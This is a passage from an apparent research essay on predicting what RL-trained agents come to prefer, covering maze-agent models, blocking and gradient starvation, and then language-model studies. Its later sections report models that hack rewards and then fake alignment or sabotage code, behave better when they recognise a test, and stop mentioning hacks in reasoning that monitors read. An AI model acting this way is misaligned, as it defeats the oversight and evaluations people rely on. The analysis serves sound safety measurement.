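The first term is the expected reward. The second is the entropy h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The entropy term prevents the agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ controls how strongly.

The gradient of J has three factors, by the chain rule. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p), which simplifies to 1 − τv. The derivative of p with respect to v is p(1 − p), and that of v with respect to *w* is SᵀΦ, writing Φ for the goal's list of features. So

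change in *w* ∝ (1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × SᵀΦ

Without the entropy term, this is the average update of the toy mouse at its fork. S sets how strongly the network registers each feature. During a stage, training moves *w* in a straight line, because the direction of the update, SᵀΦ, depends only on the goal and on S. The update reaches zero, and *w* stops moving, when the goal's value v reaches 1/τ.

All the settings of *w* that give the goal this value form a flat surface (a hyperplane), and *w* moves perpendicular to it. Each stage of training therefore projects *w* onto the new goal's surface, moving it to the nearest point there. This is the smallest change to the latent variables that makes the new goal worth 1/τ, so it leaves in place any old preferences that don't conflict with that value.

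For any other object, the projection gives a simple rule:

new value = old value + (1/τ − goal's old value) × (overlap of object with goal) / (overlap of goal with itself)

The overlap between two objects is the sum of the entries of the matrix SSᵀ for every pairing of a feature of the first object with a feature of the second.

### A worked example

These are some of the published entries of SSᵀ:

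| | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.477 | −0.414 | 0.352 | 0.449 |
| Blue | −0.477 | 4.838 | −0.125 | 0.250 | 0.331 |
| Cross | −0.414 | −0.125 | 8.882 | −0.792 | −1.456 |
| Diamond | 0.352 | 0.250 | −0.792 | 3.500 | −1.178 |

The fitted τ is 0.698, so a fully trained goal has a value of 1/0.698 = 1.43. Suppose all values start at zero and the agent trains on red crosses.

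- Red cross with itself: 4.516 + 8.882 − 0.414 − 0.414 = 12.570
- Blue cross with red cross: −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866
- Red ring with red cross: 4.516 − 0.414 + 0.449 − 1.456 = 3.095

The blue cross is then worth 1.43 × 7.866 / 12.570 = 0.90, and the red ring 1.43 × 3.095 / 12.570 = 0.35. If the agent goes to one of the two, it goes to the cross with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.54)), or about 63%.

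For an agent trained on red diamonds, the same steps give 0.60 for a blue diamond and 0.68 for a red ring, so colour counts slightly more than shape. The reward was the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from S.

That second result is fragile, though. The fitted starting value of each latent variable is −0.372, not zero, which gives every object in the example a negative value before training. It gives a red ring −2.04 and a blue diamond −1.57, so the ring has more ground to make up. Running the same projection from the fitted start changes the predictions considerably:

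| Trained on | Choice | From zero | From the fitted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross over red ring | 63% | 87% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond over red ring | 48% | 57% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond over red plus | 39% | 33% |

With the fitted start, the diamond beats the ring but still loses to the plus. One pair of objects evidently can't settle whether colour or shape matters more, which is a good reason to average over many pairs.

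Two stages take one more projection. After training on red diamonds from zero, a red cross is already worth 0.60, because it is red. The second stage only has to supply the remaining 0.83, and red and cross share it. The table gives the values of single features under four histories:

| History (starting from zero) | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
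| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The diamond keeps nearly all its value through a stage that never rewards it (0.63 to 0.60). Red gets stronger when it is repeated. The cross reaches a value of 0.36 when it comes second, compared with 0.97 when it is trained alone. The order also determines which shape the agent prefers. When offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, it chooses the cross 44% of the time after the third history and 60% after the fourth. The gap is wider from the fitted start, at 39% and 73%.

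Goals with no shared feature usually have small overlaps. A blue diamond and a red cross have an overlap of only −1.04, so their directions in the latent space are almost at right angles. Projections at right angles do not interfere with each other, so their order makes little difference.

Distractors change the direction of the update. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond, and the agent is at first equally likely to go to the cross, the diamond or neither. Before S is applied, the push is +2/3 on cross and −1/3 on diamond, but only +1/3 on red, because both objects are red. A distractor that shares one feature with the goal therefore works like a distinguishing level for the other feature.

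### How good the predictions are

The model has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents: 55 entries of S, plus τ and the starting value. Brown and Young measured its error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities of the three outcomes, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They also fitted simpler versions of the model. The right-hand column shows a harder test, in which they fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training and then used it to predict the outcome probabilities for agents with two stages.

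| Version | Loss on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No feature confusion | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Any model in which values are linear in the features must have a loss of at least 0.125 on all agents. Brown and Young found this floor by fitting feature values directly to each agent's choices, which took 2,980 parameters. The full model gets 89% of the way from chance to the floor, while the version that uses only the last training stage gets 67%, so someone who knew only the final training objective would predict agents' choices considerably less well.

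Training order appears to have almost no effect in the middle column. Brown and Young conclude that order has real effects but explains a relatively small part of the variation in preferences. That seems right as an average over these histories, but the average includes agents trained in a single stage, for which order cannot matter, and agents whose two goals shared no feature.

The right-hand column is also the cleaner comparison. The full model, the version without order and the version with only the last stage are identical for one-stage agents, so fitting them to those agents should give essentially the same S. Any difference between them on two-stage agents must then come from how they handle the history. In the middle column, fitting can adjust each version's S to make up for what that version leaves out.

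Brown and Young also tested the model on held-out training histories, leaving out a quarter of them at a time. The loss was 0.153, barely higher than when they fitted the model to all the histories. A model fitted to agents trained without distractors predicted the agents trained with distractors about equally well.

The paper reports that the model predicts the right object 87.7% of the time, again leaving out near ties, but 79.0% of the time after removing "neither" and rescaling the other two outcomes. Rescaling can't change which object the model ranks higher, so the drop must come from pairs that previously counted as near ties because the agent seldom went to either object. The 79.0% is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 89.73% for Elo scores, which also concerns choices between two objects. Elo scores have a large advantage, though, because they are based on the same agent's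 other choices.

Letting each agent value each of the 24 objects separately lowers the floor from 0.125 to 0.092. Some of that gain must be noise, since this fit uses 7,152 numbers, but some may be real if certain agents value a red cross more than their separate values for red and cross would suggest. Brown and Young tried adding interactions between features, and the result (0.161) was worse than the full model, though that version also left out feature confusion.

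### Blocking in animal learning

Brown and Young point out that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which describes how animals learn that a cue such as a light or a tone predicts food. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, writes it as

change in strengths = learning rate × cues present × (reward − summed strength of cues present)

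The term in brackets is the prediction error. The latent policy gradient has the same form, because 1 − τv equals τ × (1/τ − v), with 1/τ in place of the reward and the goal's features in place of the cues. The additional factor p(1 − p) changes the speed of learning but not its end point.

The Rescorla–Wagner model was designed to account for effects like blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food and a tone is then added to the light, the animal learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. In the worked example, red corresponds to the light and the cross to the tone. The model also covers overshadowing, in which two cues trained together each gain less than they would alone. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* explains that the model can account for this because it has a separate salience term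 for each cue. In the worked example, the salient cross overshadows red, which is worth 0.47 after training on red crosses and 0.80 after training on red diamonds.

How much value a new feature loses to blocking therefore depends on what the shared feature was paired with before. In the worked example, the cross loses 63% of its value when it comes second, but the diamond loses only 37%, although the cross is much more salient. Red had gained more value beside the weak diamond than beside the strong cross, so it blocked the cross more. *PALMS* (2026) also gives a reason not to assume that salience protects a new cue. In its simulations of animal learning, making the new cue more salient appeared to reduce blocking, but the gap between the blocked cue and its unblocked control remained large.

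Brown and Young's model also predicts overexpectation, which Gershman describes as an effect that occurs when an animal learns about two cues separately and then receives the usual reward for both together. The strengths it has learned for the two cues add up to more than the reward, so its response to each cue weakens. In the model, starting from zero, training on blue diamonds and then red crosses makes a blue cross worth 1.68. Rewarding blue crosses in a third stage would lower that to 1.43, with blue falling from 0.75 to 0.66 and cross from 0.93 to 0.77.

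A real agent probably wouldn't behave this way, because going to the goal more reliably never lowers its reward. The fall comes from the entropy term, which Brown and Young added to represent imperfect agents. Their training histories had at most two stages, so adding a third would be a good test of whether 1/τ describes something about training or is mainly a convenience for fitting.

The animal evidence is disputed. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate blocking. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replied that their methods may be to blame, including how salient the cues were. The Rescorla–Wagner model also gets some results wrong. One of Gershman's examples is backward blocking, in which an animal learns about two cues together, then about one alone, and its response to the other falls. Brown and Young's model mostly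 lacks this effect too. Training on red diamonds after red crosses lowers the cross only from 0.97 to 0.82. About two thirds of that fall comes from the negative entry between cross and diamond, and the other third comes from the extra practice with red, through the smaller negative entry between cross and red. The two models are mathematically similar, so it is reasonable to check whether one fails where the other does.

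### Gradient starvation and lost plasticity

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes an effect that closely resembles blocking in neural networks that learn to classify labelled examples. Once a network classifies an example correctly by using one feature, the example contributes little further gradient, so the network may not learn other useful features. Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, in a simplified network trained on two classes.

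In a small experiment, a network was trained to separate two classes of dots on a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the dots were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. The remaining error was almost zero, so training did not push the network to use the vertical coordinate as well.

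The same mechanism, with reward in place of the label, would explain why agents learn little about the cross when red is repeated. Brown and Young also suggest that far longer training might make salience and early goals matter less, but in the dots experiment longer training did not help, nor did several standard remedies such as weight decay. Penalizing the size of the network's outputs did help. Nobody seems to have tried this penalty on the maze agents. If starvation causes blocking, the penalty ought to weaken it.

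Loss of plasticity is a more general problem. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would a freshly initialised one. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that standard methods gradually lose plasticity when training continues on changing data, in both image classification and reinforcement learning. The cause remains unclear. PPO also loses plasticity, and Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount lost depended significantly on how widely the agent varied its actions.

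Lost plasticity might explain why a second goal has a weaker effect. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found that the loss was most pronounced early in training, so one stage could be enough to cause it. However, they used a different algorithm on simulated control tasks.

Brown and Young's comparisons count against lost plasticity as the main explanation. They compared two groups that met a new feature in the second stage. One group's first goal had shared a feature with the second goal, and the other's had not. Both groups had already been through one stage, so a general loss of plasticity should have affected both, but only the group with a shared feature showed the marked weakening. Reward also recovered quickly after the goal changed, which suggests that the networks could still learn. Brown and Young say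 only that their findings are consistent with lost plasticity, which may well contribute to an effect that is mostly blocking.

Persistence needs neither explanation. In a second stage without distractors, the old goal is absent, so the agent is never penalised for wanting it.

### What the experiment kept fixed

Brown and Young used one architecture, one algorithm and one family of mazes, so the matrix S mixes the influence of the network, the algorithm and the way the objects were drawn. They drew red, green and blue each in its own colour channel, which avoids the overlap that made yellow hard to interpret in the earlier mazes. Training a different architecture on the same histories and comparing the two matrices would show how much of S depends on the network.

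Some entries also need careful interpretation. The hollow diamond ranks as the weakest shape in Brown and Young's fitted matrix, but no agent ever trained on a hollow diamond. Its diagonal entry therefore reflects only how agents treated the shape after training on others, not how quickly they learn to value it.

Each agent had a single random seed. The large number of similar histories partly makes up for this, since a finding about shared features rests on many agents with different colours and shapes. But these histories don't show how much two agents with the same history would differ, and that difference was sometimes large among the agents trained on yellow lines. The floor of 0.125 doesn't measure this difference, because Brown and Young fitted it to each agent's own choices, including whatever was due to luck. A more useful limit would come from training two agents on every history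 and using each agent's choices to predict the other's. If these predictions did no better than 0.151, the model would already be predicting about as well as the history allows.

The larger gap is that Brown and Young varied which objects earned reward and in what order, but not how often or how much. The model can be extended to both cases, and the resulting predictions look easy to test. If a goal earns a reward of R instead of 1, the first factor of the update becomes R − τv and the goal's final value becomes R/τ, so half the reward should produce half the value. This prediction would probably fail in set-ups that rescale rewards automatically.

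Suppose that one stage of training mixes red crosses and red diamonds. The update stops only when both are worth 1/τ, whatever the proportion, so their relative frequency should affect how fast the agent learns but not what it finally prefers. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term gradient starvation, studied a simple case in which one feature appeared in every example and another only in some. The frequent feature slowed the learning of the rarer one. In practice, training may end before the agent has fully learned the rarer feature. Varying both the proportion and the length of training would show whether the effect of frequency lasts.

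No one seems to have independently tested the latent policy gradient on other agents yet, but researchers have begun to ask similar questions about language models. *may research note* describes training a model to prioritise one of nine constraints and measuring how far this moved it towards each of the others. The resulting 9×9 table has much the same purpose as SSᵀ. SSᵀ is symmetric by construction, so the overlap of red with ring equals that of ring with red, but a measured table can be asymmetric, which could matter. *where do llm values come from* also tries to predict how later training changes a model's values, and notes that fewer studies predict behaviour than interpret the training data.

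The order of training matters in language models too. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports on models trained in two stages, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Each stage used pairs of answers in which people had preferred one for that quality, and the paper measured the margin by which the model favoured the preferred answers. Training on harmlessness second cut the margin for helpfulness by 69%, while the reverse order cut the margin for harmlessness by only 24%. The earlier preferences faded more than those of the maze agents, perhaps because the two aims partly conflict. After training on harmlessness alone, the model favoured the more helpful answer in 38% of pairs. In Brown and Young's terms, the two goals would have a negative overlap, and each stage would undo some of the other.

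## How to apply the same tests to language models

A language model is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. One answer to one question is an episode. Unlike the mouse, which started from random weights, a language model starts reward training with habits it learned in pretraining, when it was trained to predict enormous amounts of text. For example, one model tends to work through a sum in words, while another writes a short program for it. Initialisations therefore differ far more between model families than between random seeds.

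Most of the experiments below use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and pays 1 or 0. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and computes

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

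If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Rare and common behaviours

Suppose one behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the baseline is the expected reward. If the model produces the behaviour with probability p, the policy-gradient update raises the behaviour's logit by an average of p(1 − p) times the learning rate. The table assumes that the learning rate is 1 and that only this logit changes.

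| | Sampled 1 time in 10 | Sampled 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the logit at the first update | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Average updates needed to reach a probability of 50% | 14 | about 10,000 |
| Chance that a group of 16 answers contains it | 81% | 0.16% |

When the common behaviour has become dominant, the rare one is still almost as rare as it was at the start. GRPO narrows the gap between them because a single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, but only about one group in 625 contains such a success.

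The size of the gap depends on the algorithm. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised update that multiplies each probability by an exponential of the advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If every such update doubled the odds of the rewarded behaviour, the common behaviour would need about 3 updates to reach 50% and the rare one about 13. Under either rule, a behaviour with zero probability stays at zero.

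This limit applies to each small change, not necessarily to the end result. A model could arrive at a style of answer it never produced at the start, as long as each intermediate style sometimes appeared and was rewarded.

### Random and wrong rewards

One way to test how much the reward contributes is to remove the information it carries. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five reward rules and otherwise identical settings. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

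| Rule for paying a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| The answer contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI went through the same training. With random or wrong rewards, their performance mostly stayed flat or got worse. The reward rules and the algorithm were the same, so the difference in results must come from how the models already differed before this training.

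Shao and colleagues traced part of the improvement under random rewards to what they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) During training, the share of answers with code gradually rose to 95.6%.

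That shift can't account for the whole gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, moving from 65% to 95.6% code would have raised the overall score to about 59%, which is 10 of the 21.4 points gained. Shao and colleagues also broke down the gains by problem and found that, averaged over the reward rules, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. Some of the rest may have come from other habits, such as less repetition.

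The same reward can make code more common in one model's answers and less common in another's. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model in the same family, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of its answers with code were correct, against 61.5% of those in words. Rewarding correct answers made it write less code, and the switch to words accounted for 94% of its average gain. Someone who knew that correct answers were rewarded could easily have predicted whether code would become more or less common, but only if they also knew the two accuracies.

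Shao and colleagues then changed the habit directly by forcing each answer to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they gave the answer-box reward only to answers without Python, that reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-label reward still improved its MATH-500 score under the same restriction, so code reasoning was only one of the habits that training brought out.

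### Why a coin flip can change a model

With random rewards, the average advantage of every answer is zero, so the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a safeguard GRPO shares with PPO, keeps them from doing so. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set amount from its old value, typically 20% in either direction, the algorithm ignores any advantage that would push it further away but still applies those that would bring it back.

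In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pulls it back if it crosses either one. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't cross its upper limit, because that limit is 1.02. Clipping therefore never pulls it down, but does pull it up if it falls below 0.68. As a result, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely, whatever the rewards are.

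When Shao and colleagues switched off clipping in three different ways, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps. Some runs improved and others deteriorated, depending on the seed. This supports the clipping explanation, but it also makes any single run with random rewards weak evidence, because its result is partly a random walk.

Chen and colleagues dispute the explanation. They derive a bound on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping mainly lowers the policy's entropy, which makes the model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. That last point seems right, because a model whose most likely answer is wrong would give that answer more often. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, which conflicts with the earlier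 finding that these gains occurred mostly in Qwen2.5. Oertell and colleagues, whose objection they discuss, found that random rewards did not consistently help and could do harm. The results evidently depend on the model, the settings and probably the random seed.

### Memorised answers

Wu and colleagues instead attribute the Qwen results to the model having been trained on the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's completion rate was zero, which is hard to explain unless MATH-500 was in its pretraining data.

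They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with 5 or 10 calculation steps, and trained on 700 and tested on 300. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 gains exaggerate what random rewards can do, but it doesn't isolate memorisation as the cause. The new problems were long sums instead of competition questions, so the model's other habits may have been less useful. The reward also differed. It was a score from 0 to 1 for how close the answer was, because the model so rarely got answers with many decimals exactly right. And on the 10-step problems the model's tokens typically had probabilities of around 0.5, where clipping has little net effect. New competition questions make a closer comparison. On the 2025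 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions postdate the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for evidence of the memorisation account, and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what the experiment is meant to establish.

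Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better without the official chat template, a standard wrapper around each question. Much of the apparent improvement brought the model back to its score without the template. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards need not reflect improved capability.

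Under all of these explanations, the gain comes from something other than information in the reward. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control, much like the invisible coin in CoinRun. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random rewards. The 7.7-point difference does not fully describe the effect of correct rewards, however, because they changed the model in a different way. Under correct rewards, code reasoning first rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

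### Changing the starting point on purpose

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of PPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Model families differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to identify which habit matters. A better experiment, which the paper also reports, adds a habit to one model and keeps the rewards the same.

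Before the reward training, Qwen was already more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon a failing approach, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. To test whether this explained Qwen's better results, the researchers briefly trained Llama on worked examples of these behaviours and then repeated the reward training. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Two control versions, one with empty reasoning and one with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at roughly 30 to 35%, so extra length alone did not help.

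Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. The preparation apparently only needed to make checking and backtracking common enough for the reward to reinforce them, not to teach Llama how to solve the puzzles. When the preparation included all four behaviours, reward training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened working backwards and setting subgoals. But when either of those last two appeared with backtracking alone, it persisted. The reward's effect on one habit therefore depends on which others are available.

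Worked Countdown examples closely resemble the test, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing the pretraining. They selected one set of mathematical web pages rich in the four behaviours and another with almost none, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both in the same format. They then trained Llama further on one set or the other, using 8.3 million tokens in each case. After the same reward training, the version given the rich set did about as well as Qwen, while the version given the other set improved little. Exposure to Qwen's style can't explain the difference, because both sets were in that style.

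In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. It included up to three collections of solved problems with recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contained solutions in two styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contained solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to grade-school problems and tracked which format the models used.

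A model with 150 million weights typically settled on a single answer format within one pass over the training questions and almost stopped using the others. It usually settled on the most accurate format, even when another was more common at first. In one case, 62% of the model's answers were initially in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but it ended up using TinyGSM.

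The policy gradient predicts this. Each format's logit changes by its share of answers multiplied by the difference between its accuracy and the average accuracy. If we assume that 30% of TinyGSM answers, 15% of OpenMathInstruct1 answers and none of the others are right, the average accuracy is 17.7%. TinyGSM's logit then rises by 0.034 and OpenMathInstruct1's falls by 0.017.

The next case is an exception to the rule. Zhao and colleagues increased the number of passes over OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining from four to eight. The new model began with a similar mixture of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again the more accurate. This time, however, the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant and overall accuracy fell, even though the reward was the same. Perhaps the extra passes had made that format quicker to improve under training, a difference that would not be visible in its initial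 share or accuracy. The result could also be due to chance, because training that favours a single format can magnify small differences. Only repeated runs of both mixtures could rule that out.

A sample of answers taken before reward training doesn't fully describe the initialisation, and this also holds across model sizes. A model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on all three collections, came to answer mostly in ordinary language, even though that was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. The smaller model had settled on TinyGSM after the same pretraining.

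The algorithm's settings affected how completely one format took over more than which format it was. With a stronger penalty for departing from the pretrained model, some answers remained in ordinary language, and final accuracy was about the same. GRPO produced the same convergence as PPO, but less stably. Expert iteration, which repeatedly retrains the original model on its own correct answers, produced only a mild shift.

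Reward also reinforced details that could not have affected the score. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model only on TinyGSM, and it mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the comments in its code. After reward training, it consistently used one kind. As with the corner in the mouse's maze, reward can strengthen whatever regularly accompanies success.

These experiments vary the starting point, whereas the 2026 language-model studies described earlier vary how much of each thing the model is trained on, or in what order. Repeating those sweeps from several pretrained models would vary both factors in a crossed design, which takes much less compute in mazes. Pretraining models as small as those in *Echo Chamber* may be the most practical way to do this.

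### The same reward under different prompts

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what a model learns from being rewarded for cheating. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. For example, a coding model might make a program exit before the tests can fail. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the tricks worked.

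The model learned to use reward hacks. It also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code. In other runs, the training instructions described reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

Both kinds of run rewarded the same behaviour under the same rule. If anything, permission should make hacking start earlier and so increase the number of rewarded hacks. Predicting tendencies from how often each behaviour earned reward would therefore get the comparison wrong.

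The blocking effect from the maze experiments suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a model has a general weight for gaming the task, which is active under every prompt, and another for doing what the prompt allows, which is active only when the prompt gives permission and is already strong from pretraining. In this example, whose numbers are invented, training continues until the model games 99% of the tasks. When both weights are active, training changes them by equal amounts.

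| Invented example | Trained without permission | Trained with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming at the start of training | 10% | 88% |
| Gaming at the end of training | 99% | 99% |
| Gaming on a new task, without permission | 99% | 29% |

When the model has permission, an existing habit already produces the rewarded behaviour, so training changes the general weight less. The two models behave the same way on the training tasks but very differently elsewhere.

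Blocking alone would not explain why a model that games coding tests would also help malicious users. That link probably comes from pretraining, because in human writing people who cheat against instructions are often untrustworthy in other ways, while people who exploit a loophole on request are not. If so, the prompt's wording determines which of the model's existing associations the reward strengthens.

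The reward distribution still matters. A prompt is one of the features that accompany reward, like the colour of the line in the maze. But Brown and Young's model, which takes only a list of rewarded objects, would make the same prediction for both kinds of run. To distinguish them, it would need an entry for what the prompt permitted and a salience matrix that reflected what the language model had learned from text. Experimenters who test a range of rewards in language models should therefore keep the exact wording of the prompts fixed or vary it deliberately.

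### When a model recognises a test

The mouse had no way of knowing whether it was in a training maze or a test maze. A language model has read about AI evaluations and may notice that it is in one. If it behaves better when it notices, the measured tendency is a mixture:

measured rate = (share of tests recognised × rate when recognised) + (share not recognised × rate when not recognised)

Suppose that a model cheats on 2% of the tests it recognises as tests and on 20% of the others. If it recognises 30% of them, the measured rate is 14.6%. If further training raises the share it recognises to 80%, the measured rate falls to 5.6%. The model still cheats at the same rate in each situation, but a graph of the sweep would suggest that the training had removed more than half of the tendency.

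Developers now treat it as a standard concern that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance within its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Testers can build tests from ordinary tasks so that the model has little to recognise. They can also vary how obvious the test is and see whether the rate of the measured behaviour changes.

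A test that resembles the training can also mislead, even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their misaligned model ordinary safety training in a chat format, it behaved well on chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted as an agent, so chat tests alone would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

### When stated reasoning stops matching behaviour

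Language models offer a kind of evidence that maze agents don't, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model is about to exploit a flawed test, this reasoning often includes the plan to do so. Counting such plans is a possible but uncertain way to measure a tendency. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that monitoring this reasoning is effective for detecting misbehaviour but may be fragile when training procedures or data change.

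Reading a model's written reasoning can fail to reveal hacking when training acts on that reasoning. Google estimated this effect in a small run that was not part of any released model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's report. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

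Some arithmetic shows how misleading the word count was. Assume that the number of hacks rose in line with the features associated with them, and start from 100:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, silent hacks quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop must therefore have come from the model using fewer of the telltale words even when it did mention a hack. Anyone tracking those words would have concluded that hacking was falling steeply when it was increasing.

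In a comparable run without direct training pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions, although only two runs were compared. The policy gradient may explain the effect simply. If hacking still earned reward and mentioning it lowered the reward, then hacking without mentioning it earned the most reward, so training would reinforce it. At the start, the model already left about one in nine hacks unmentioned, which is often enough for training to strengthen the behavior quickly.

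Reasoning can stop matching behaviour even without such pressure. Late in Gandhi and colleagues' training of Qwen on Countdown, the model stopped writing sentences that checked its results and instead tried one solution after another until it found the right one. A count of checking statements would have shown a decline in checking, even though Qwen was still checking its results in a different form.

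The safer measure is what the agent does when two tendencies conflict, as with the mouse. For reward hacking, researchers can give the model tasks in which the exploit and an honest solution lead to visibly different programs, then inspect the programs it writes. The model's written reasoning is still worth recording, because comparing it with the programs gives the share of hacks that go unmentioned. If that share rises during a sweep, the rewards may be changing what the model writes about its behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

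## What the measurements imply for theories of how agents form values

The experiments on mice, coin-runners and language models measured tendencies, but most theories of how trained agents develop are about values, goals or motivations. Saying that an agent has one of these claims more than saying it has a tendency, so a measured tendency supports such a theory only if it also has some of the other features of a value.

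### What would make a tendency a value

In psychology, a value is usually a general idea of what is desirable that guides a person's behaviour in many different situations. The CoinRun agent's habit of moving right falls well short of that. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going, past the only place where it had ever found a coin. The mouse's pull towards cheese does better on some tests than on others:

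| Test | Why it matters | How the pull towards cheese does |
|---|---|---|
| New routes | A fixed sequence of moves fails when the route changes | Passes: the mouse finds cheese in mazes it has never seen |
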